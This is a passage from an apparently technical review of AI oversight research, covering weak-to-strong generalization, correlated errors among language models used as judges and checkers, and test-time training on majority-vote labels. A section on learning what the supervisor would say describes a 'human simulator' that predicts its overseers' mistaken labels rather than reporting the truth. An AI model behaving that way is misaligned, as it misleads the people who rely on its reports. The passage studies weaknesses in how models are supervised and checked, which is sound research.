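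The student improved mainly by copying fewer of its teacher's mistakes. In a few cases, it agreed with its teacher less often than it was right, which on yes-or-no questions means it copied fewer than half of the teacher's errors. But the student's confidence after such training is poor evidence that it is correct, because the training rewarded confidence in both right and wrong answers.

Another approach is to distrust both models when they disagree. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to raise the PGR on a set of chat preferences. Two human researchers had reached 23% after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 97% in five days.

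One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 93%, looks for a pattern in the student's hidden states that seems to separate true from false, without using correct answers. If the verdict from this pattern differs from the teacher's answer, at least one must be wrong, so the method gives that example very little weight in training. If they agree, the example keeps a high weight whenever either source is confident, even if both are wrong.

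The 97% is probably optimistic, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring against a hidden answer key. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Another method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no statistically significant improvement.

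Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether agreement between two weak teachers identifies answers worth training on. Keeping only the answers on which two teachers agreed helped five students and hurt three, compared with choosing the teacher's answers at random. A small network that predicted from the teacher's hidden states whether its answer was correct was a better filter for all eight students. The network had learned this from questions with known answers on another benchmark, so the method still needed an answer key, but not for the new questions.

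### Equally accurate teachers with different errors

A teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how much its student improves. Burns and colleagues showed this by changing the pattern of a teacher's errors while keeping their number the same.

In the simplest version, teacher and student were linear classifiers that judged science answers from the hidden states of a larger model. The teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. The student learned those mistakes and was barely more accurate than the teacher. A student trained instead on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's error rate, was much more accurate than those labels. Random errors follow no pattern, so with enough examples a student can average them out.

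A third version added random errors to a teacher whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student was roughly as accurate as the teacher had been without the added errors. It removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, just as averaging many samples reduces variance but not bias.

The researchers also tried errors that followed a simple rule, such as mislabeling the longest questions. Students learned these errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors, and the PGR varied widely between error patterns even though the teachers were equally accurate. So a student of any size may repeat its teacher's mistakes if those mistakes follow an easy rule.

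The most extreme test added the teacher's verdict to every question, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student only had to repeat what it read. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The large model still had the knowledge that had let it beat its teacher before, but copying the verdict was now easier than using that knowledge.

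### Learning what the supervisor would say

People who supervise an advanced AI may create the same problem without writing their verdict into the question. Suppose a person labels 100 answers and gets 90 right. A model that reports the truth matches 90 of the labels, while one that predicts the person's labels matches all 100, so training favors the second. Researchers call such a model a human simulator. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this possibility in theoretical work in 2022.

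More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because they also reward predicting the person's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data could learn to imitate its teacher perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. A student that often disagrees with its teacher is at least not imitating it perfectly. When the student agrees, we can't tell whether it is reporting the truth or predicting the teacher's answer.

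The experiments with weak models may understate this danger. Nobody had trained the large models to predict what small models say, but models learn a great deal from human text about what people say and where they go wrong. Larger students copied fewer mistakes in the experiments, but with human supervisors they might not, and they might even copy more. Burns and colleagues list this difference between weak models and human supervisors among the main ways their experiment differs from the situation they want to understand.

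They also worry that their tasks were too easy for the large models, which had probably seen similar questions and human answers in training. Knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to bring out. One of their image experiments partly addresses this concern, because the student was a small classifier that used features from a model trained on unlabeled images. The teacher was right on 56.6% of images, the student on 64.2% and the ceiling model on 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. So a student can beat its teacher without having seen labeled examples beforehand, although this doesn't show that it would resist imitating a person.

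A student that repeats its teacher's mistake may still contain the information needed to correct it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large student models on weak teachers' answers, then used correct answers to train a simple probe on the students' hidden states. The probe was right 78% of the time on average, noticeably more often than the students' own answers were. A probe on the same models before fine-tuning reached 72%. Again, the researchers needed correct answers to find the information.

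### When a student can't fit the mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student model trained only to copy a teacher's labels can correct the teacher's mistakes. The teacher in the paper is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative in the reverse case. This rule would mislabel an admiring review that mentions the horrible weather on the way to the cinema.

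But the teacher would correctly label many reviews with nearly the same meaning. If the student treats similar reviews alike, copying the mistake would make it get those reviews wrong too, and training penalizes each of those errors. This explanation requires the teacher to be right more than half the time on both positive and negative reviews, and enough of the mislabeled reviews to be similar to correctly labeled ones. It also depends on the student, because one that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the teacher's rule exactly.

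Lang and colleagues tested this with a student that used a pretrained model's representation of each review's meaning. The table shows the student's worst result in five training runs, measured on reviews that the rule could label.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Theory's upper limit for the student | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, where the link between mislabeled reviews and correctly labeled neighbors was weaker. An average over both kinds of review would hide this difference.

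*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a simple linear setting in which the kind of errors a teacher makes depends on the strength of its regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions. If the penalty is too weak, the teacher fits random noise in its data, and a suitably regularized student can do better. If the penalty is too strong, the teacher oversimplifies, and a student of the same kind can never do better. This resembles Burns and colleagues' finding that students remove random errors but keep systematic ones.

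The improvement can be large under favorable conditions. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyze simple two-layer networks in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. But they also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

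### Does more disagreement mean more improvement?

For numerical predictions, disagreement can even guarantee improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

$$E(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le E(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - E(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

where $E$ is the average squared difference. They call the last term the misfit. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

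The proof is geometric. Each possible set of predictions is a point, and the student can reach only the points in a certain region. Training moves the student to the point in this region closest to the teacher. The proof assumes that the truth also lies in the region and that the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

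The guarantee depends on the truth being within the student's reach. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a paper from November 2026, show what can happen otherwise. In one of their examples, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The teacher predicts $2u + z + v$. The student can use only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u + z$, and its misfit is 1. Here are two possible truths:

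| Truth | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | Student is worse by 1 |
| $-(\tfrac{1}{2}u + v)$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | Student is better by 3 |

The questions, the teacher's answers and the student's answers are identical in both cases. In the first, the teacher was right to include $v$, and the student lost useful information. In the second, the teacher got the effect of $v$ backward, and the student was better off without it. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two cases, so even the exact size of the disagreement doesn't show which model to believe.

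In Li and Cai's main case, a student inherits the part of its teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Any mistake that survives training is therefore one the student can represent, and an answer's survival is no evidence that it is true. Comparing several teachers doesn't remove the problem, because their disagreements reveal only how their errors differ, not the error they share.

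A limited number of correct answers can be enough to choose between teachers. Li and Cai prove that the number needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on how complex the students are. Their proofs cover only linear learners and squared error, and all their experiments use synthetic data, so their results don't establish how many correct answers a large language model would need.

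## Are different models independent witnesses?

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student had learned from its teacher's answers, so their agreement added little evidence. Models from different companies are trained separately, and people often treat their agreement as two separate opinions. Researchers have tested this assumption by counting how often such models are wrong on the same questions.

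### The same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (mostly ten options) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
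| HELM (four options) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Almost all pairs matched more often than they would by random guessing. The match rate is $c$ in the earlier formula for two models. When it is 60%, a confirming model has to be right more than 38% of the time for its agreement to raise confidence.

More accurate models matched more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a match rate about 13 points higher, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared base architecture 8.

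Models give some of the same supposedly wrong answers because the tests are flawed. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. On six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such questions are rare, but they probably make up a growing share of apparent errors as models make fewer real ones.

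Test writers also choose wrong options that tempt people. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) reports that on seven hard questions about Newtonian mechanics, 88–89% of students' wrong answers matched a known misconception. If two models often choose the same wrong answers, the cause may therefore be the tempting options more than any special similarity between the models. In either case, someone who relies on the models' agreement runs the same risk of accepting a wrong answer.

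In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with 60% on HELM. If the 87% is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, the baseline for random guessing is well above 33%. That share is always 100% when only one model is wrong, and it averages 67% when two models guess at random among three wrong options. The errors clearly cluster, but the two figures may not be comparable.

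### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this. If the models give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$, their observed agreement is the average over all questions of

$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

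Goel and colleagues compare this average, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option, and every question has $m$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A similarity $\kappa$ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and agree on 79%. Independent models with that accuracy would agree on 65%, so $\kappa$ is about 0.4. Two models that are each right on 40% and agree on 57% have about the same similarity, because independent models with that accuracy would agree on only 28%.

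Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two benchmarks, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models were more similar. Two models also score as similar if they merely struggle with the same questions. But similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the trend.

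Similarity also biases models that grade other models. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This may be partly because a judge that compares an answer with its own, as in a test by Kim and colleagues, will accept any mistake it would have made too.

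In weak-to-strong training, where a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher's answers, students gained more from teachers that were less similar to them. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. Students seemed to learn some facts from their teachers, as well as what the task was. When the teacher was right and a strong model trained on correct answers was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, though random differences between training runs could account for some of that.

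### How many votes is a panel worth?

The effective number of votes converts error correlation into a number of independent judges. Suppose that each of $k$ judges' errors has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The panel's average error then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

For $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

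$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

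The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The judges were each right 68% of the time on average. By the earlier formula, two independent judges with that accuracy would be wrong on about 10% of the answers they agreed on if half of their wrong answers matched. Agreement among all nine judges was therefore roughly as reliable as agreement between two independent ones.

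People disagreed about many of these sentences, but even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. On a task of choosing the better of two chatbot responses, it was worth 2.0. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0–5.8 votes, but this comparison favors people because a mistake that most of them share counts as the correct answer.

The effective number of votes doesn't measure how accurate the judges are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together provided only 1.4 effective votes, because their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A larger panel of six frontier (most capable) models and five small open models provided 3.8. Yet a vote among the first three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the larger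 panel.

In the Colombian law test, a vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. This is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but identifying that model requires an answer key. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them.

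At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answers. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### A different model or another sample

Models with correlated errors can still be more useful than more samples from one model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. The jury consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model attempted a problem once without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer was taken as the jury's answer.

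On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a jury of different models was right on 70.0%, compared with 43.3% for a vote among 32 samples from a single model. Some of this gap could come from the jury having stronger models rather than from its models making different errors. With the number of answers and the average accuracy held fixed, using different models still added 12.5 to 16.7 points, or about four or five problems.

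Other models also helped to choose among Qwen's answers. Qwen wrote 12 candidate answers to each AIME problem, and the most common one was right on 36.7% of problems. Choosing the candidate that most of the jury supported raised this to 56.7%, the highest possible score, since Qwen had no right candidate for the remaining problems. On GPQA, the score rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%.

The GPQA scores are surprisingly low. In Ding's small check, Sonnet 4.6 was right on 80% of the GPQA answers where its samples strongly agreed. If the jurors' outputs were often incomplete or hard for the software to read, the results may exaggerate how much wrong answers vary.

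Unanimous verdicts were far more reliable in mathematics than on the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | All four give the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Shared errors matter on GPQA even though the figure there is only 3.0%. These figures imply that the jury was unanimous on only about 13% of the questions, and that almost a quarter of those unanimous answers were wrong.

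To reduce the number of answers needed, the paper also tests a rule in which two models answer first and the other two answer only if the first two disagree. This rule matched the full jury's accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024. It loses little accuracy because two models that already agree can at worst tie with the other two. For the same reason, neither the rule nor the full vote can reliably correct a mistake that the first two models share.

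The same idea works for computer programs, although two correct programs rarely have identical text. In the paper, two programs agree if they give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. When all the models' programs agreed, they passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the models were split.

### A second model's surprise

A second model can also check an answer without writing one of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, the second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and software records the probability it gives to each token of that answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_T$, the cross-model perplexity is

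$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t\right)$$

If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 50% and 2%, the perplexity is 10, compared with about 1.2 if it gives them 90% and 80%. High perplexity suggests an error. The paper also tests cross-model entropy, which measures how widely the second model spreads its probability over possible tokens at each position, whichever token the first model chose. An answer can have high perplexity and low entropy if the second model is confident in a different answer.

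Both signals can flag mistakes that the first model makes confidently. On MMLU, the perplexity of the first model's answers under a second model had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. When the first model was OLMo-7B, its own entropy was no better than guessing (0.50), but the perplexity of its answers under Qwen-7B reached 0.90.

The paper concludes that a different model of the same size is enough on MMLU, because the signal's quality was unrelated to the difference in accuracy between the two models. The OLMo example only weakly supports this, since Qwen was the same size but considerably more accurate than OLMo (72% versus 56%).

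Results were weaker elsewhere. On GSM8K, perplexity had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70 for the four pairs the paper highlights, only modestly better than the first model's own entropy. For Qwen-7B's answers to trivia questions, the model's own entropy (0.82) was a better signal than the answers' perplexity under Llama-3-8B (0.75). Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers generally works better, but takes ten to a hundred times as much computation. None of these signals will help if the second model also assigns a high probability to the same wrong answer.

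### Why the overlap is 10% in one study and 60% in another

Tan and colleagues found that Llama repeated only 9.6% of Qwen's self-consistent errors, while Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, and the second is a share of only the questions both models got wrong. Suppose one model makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions. A second model is wrong on 40 of them, gives the same wrong answer on 24, and repeats it in every sample on 10. The overlap is 24 out of 40, or 60%, by Kim and colleagues' measure and 10 out of 100, or 10%, by Tan and colleagues' measure.

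The answer format matters too. *LLMs as a Jury* includes a formula for the chance that all $M$ models give the same wrong answer. If $a$ is their average accuracy, $\rho$ is the error correlation and $s$ is the chance that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer, then

$$P(\text{same wrong answer}) = s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The product is the chance that all the models fail, and $s^M$ is the chance that they then all give the tempting answer. For four models that are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives:

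| | Errors independent | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong models give the tempting answer 80% of the time | 0.3% | 5% |
| Wrong models give the tempting answer 20% of the time | 0.001% | 0.02% |

On a multiple-choice question with four options, 80% of the models that answer wrongly might well choose the same tempting option. That share is probably much lower when models write their own answers, such as the whole numbers AIME requires, so they can fail on the same questions without agreeing.

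However, two models are much less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance in free text than in multiple choice. Models that guess among three wrong options match a third of the time, while models that invent a wrong name or date would almost never match by chance. An overlap of 9.6% in free text may therefore be further above chance than one of 60% in multiple choice. An estimate of chance agreement can also account for tempting wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates it for each pair from how often other models' wrong answers match on the same questions, so a pair counts as unusually similar only if it matches more often than other models do.

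Open-ended answers can also share an error without matching exactly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities they couldn't look up. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, meaning the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. If two models put the height of a 100-meter dam at 112 and 118 meters, an exact comparison would count this as disagreement, even though both estimates are too high.

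Longer responses may not vary much between models either. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models to interpret invented psychotherapy cases. On average, their responses were as varied as 1.69 distinct interpretations, compared with 1.43 for repeated samples from one model. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different interpretations. There was no correct interpretation, so the similarity isn't evidence of shared error, and the prompt's fixed structure may explain some of it.

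### Does size or family bring more independence?

Most studies find that errors correlate less between model families than within them, but the difference is usually small. Besides the studies above, the table includes *SynthAVE* (2026), in which models judged labels for products in online shops, and *Hidden Clones* (2026), which compared 17 models that take images and text.

| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
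|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The gap is largest in *SynthAVE*, perhaps partly because it gave the same model different prompts, which are likely to produce especially similar errors. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family weren't measurably more correlated than others.

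Differences in ability, which often come with differences in size, seem to matter more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. In the Colombian law test, models clustered by accuracy rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made errors that were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes, but it compared only a few models.

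But a low correlation doesn't make a model a good checker. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the frontier models were wrong about 11% of the time and the small open models about 34%. Putting these rates and the correlations into the earlier joint-error formula gives the following estimates for someone who checks a frontier model's choice between two responses:

| | Second frontier model | Small open model |
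|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| First model's errors that the second exposes | 50% | 57% |
| Questions on which the two disagree | 11% | 35% |
| Disagreements in which the first model is wrong | 50% | 18% |

The small model exposes slightly more errors, but only because it disagrees about three times as often, mostly with correct answers. A difference in size therefore gives more independence than a difference in family, but a smaller model's independence comes largely from making additional mistakes.

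A much larger model is usually the better check on a small one, even when both are from the same family, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment with probes. The strongest models can't be checked this way because no much larger model is available. A comparably accurate model from another company is the more practical choice for them, although it would miss about half of the errors in this example.

People could also choose models by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models' responses to everyday prompts by measuring how much a compression program could shrink two responses together. The program needs less space when the responses share phrases and structure. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Choosing models this way needed no answer key, but it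 removed only about one wrong answer in ten.

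## What happens when models are trained to agree?

People use agreement to judge a model's answers, but developers can also train a model by rewarding it for giving the same answer repeatedly. This training makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because the reward makes the most common answer more common whether or not it is true. If the trained model gives the same answer in 95% of its samples, the answer may be right, or the training may have produced the agreement.

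### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model on questions without known answers by repeating four steps:

1. The model answers each question 64 times.
2. Software takes the most common answer as the label, as if it were known to be correct.
3. The software gives 32 of the responses a reward of 1 if they match the label and 0 if they don't.
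4. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model answers the questions again.

The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the same questions it was later tested on, but without their answers. It also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

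Some of the improvement may not come from better math skills. Before training, a smaller model got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 36.3% of the medium ones, which is odd if the test measures only skill. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072, so the model had probably learned, among other things, to finish its answers.

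### The same reward on two questions

An invented example shows how the reward affects individual questions. On question 1, 60% of the model's samples give the right answer. On question 2, 30% give the right answer, 50% give the same tempting wrong answer, and 20% give various other wrong answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far one round of training can move these shares. If $p$ is the share of the majority answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for changing the model, the largest possible new share is

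$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that each round doubles them:

| Share of samples | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, right answer | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Question 2, right answer | 30% | 20% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
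| Question 2, tempting wrong answer | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

Average agreement on the two questions rises from 55% to 95%, while average accuracy rises only from 45% to 50%. With more rounds, accuracy stays at 50%, which is what a majority vote would have achieved without training. Agreement also becomes less useful for telling the two questions apart. Before training, it was 10 percentage points higher on the question the majority got right, and afterward it is only 2 points higher.

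Real training can do better than this. On a set of problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, Zuo and colleagues' smaller model ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. This would be impossible if each question trained the model separately, so learning from some questions must have helped it answer others.

### Why training on wrong labels can help

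When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, its majority answer, which served as the label, was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Even when the label is wrong, a wrong response correctly gets no reward if it differs from the label. This happened often because the model's wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up just 16.6% of its responses.

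The 92% is less impressive given that the model was right only about 13% of the time. Software that never gave a reward would have been correct on about 87% of the responses. Accuracy is also much lower when many wrong responses give the same answer. On question 2, the software initially rewards the 50% of responses that share a wrong answer and withholds the reward from the 30% that are right, so it is correct on only 20% of responses. This falls to about 2% after four rounds.

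*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers another explanation for the gains. All questions share the model's parameters, so when training uses many questions at once, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore do serious harm only if they push the parameters in the same direction. In five models, Wilson found that they did so no more than random rewards would. An update based on majority answers was as similar to one based on correct answers as two updates based on correct answers were to each other. However, these findings apply to single updates, and training on correct answers still gave better final results.

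In an extreme case, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, and its accuracy on other problems still improved. So a model's improvement after training on its own majority answers doesn't show that those answers were right.

### When the gains turn into collapse

He et al. call a reward intrinsic if it depends only on the model's own outputs. Some intrinsic rewards measure agreement among samples, while others measure the model's certainty, for example from its token probabilities. They show mathematically that all intrinsic rewards make the model more likely to give the answers it already gave most often, which helps only if those answers tend to be right.

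Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 math problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked at least as well as rewarding the correct one. Then the model's accuracy fell while its answers kept agreeing more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that the share of correct rewards in this run fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps.

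He and colleagues then tried five intrinsic rewards with many training settings. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding high probability made responses very short, while rewarding low entropy often led models to pad their responses with repeated tokens.

Rewards for agreement seem to be safer than rewards for certainty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on five small models and six benchmarks. Counting their results gives the following totals for the 30 combinations:

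| Method | What it rewards | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | Certainty | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| TTRL | The majority answer | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Co-Reward | Agreement across versions of a question | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO (their own) | A majority answer, with weaker updates when agreement is low | 27 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the rises and falls are under a percentage point and could be due to chance, but the gap between RENT and the other methods is too wide for that.

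One thing that helps predict whether a run will collapse is the number of training problems. In He and colleagues' experiments, training for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, but 600 steps on 512 or more did. They suggest that a model trained on a few problems mostly memorizes their answers and changes little otherwise. This may be why Zuo and colleagues, whose benchmarks had at most 500 questions, saw mostly gains.

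The other predictor is the model's initial accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all four methods collapsed in only two combinations, the two with the lowest initial accuracy (0.8% and 0.3%). Both used AIME 2025, which has just 30 problems, so a small dataset doesn't prevent collapse if the model has almost no right answers to reinforce.

He and colleagues propose using the collapse to measure a model's potential. They trained seven models on their own majority answers and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct, which ranged from 34 to 383. The models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The first model to collapse gained 0.4 percentage points on AIME 2024, and the last gained 17.1. He and colleagues say the measure needs no answer key, but they define it by the share of correct rewards. A developer without an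 answer key couldn't calculate that share and would see only the rising agreement.

### How a question locks into one answer

Training seldom corrects a model's wrong answer to the question it is being trained on. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for certainty. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already favored, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

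When two answers start with nearly equal probabilities, chance can decide between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues studied this on multiple-choice questions in *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026). If the runner-up happens to win the first few votes, training makes it more likely to win the next ones. In one of their simulations, the runner-up won 30% of the time. They count a question as locked once one answer's probability reaches 95%. They continued training on 1,792 locked questions, and none switched to another answer.

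They could also forecast which answer would win before training, using the initial probabilities and how strongly an update to one answer affects the others. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. So the 95% agreement on a locked question partly reflects a small initial lead and some early luck, rather than new evidence about the answer.

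### Attempts to keep wrong majorities from spreading

Wang and colleagues' method, like drawing more samples, guards only against labels that win by chance. It can't correct a model whose most common answer is wrong. They report that it matched or beat the best of the other three methods in 24 of 30 combinations, but this count includes the two in which every method collapsed.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, focus on weak majorities. A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same question. If a share $f$ of the responses gets the reward, the strength of the push toward each of them is

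$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

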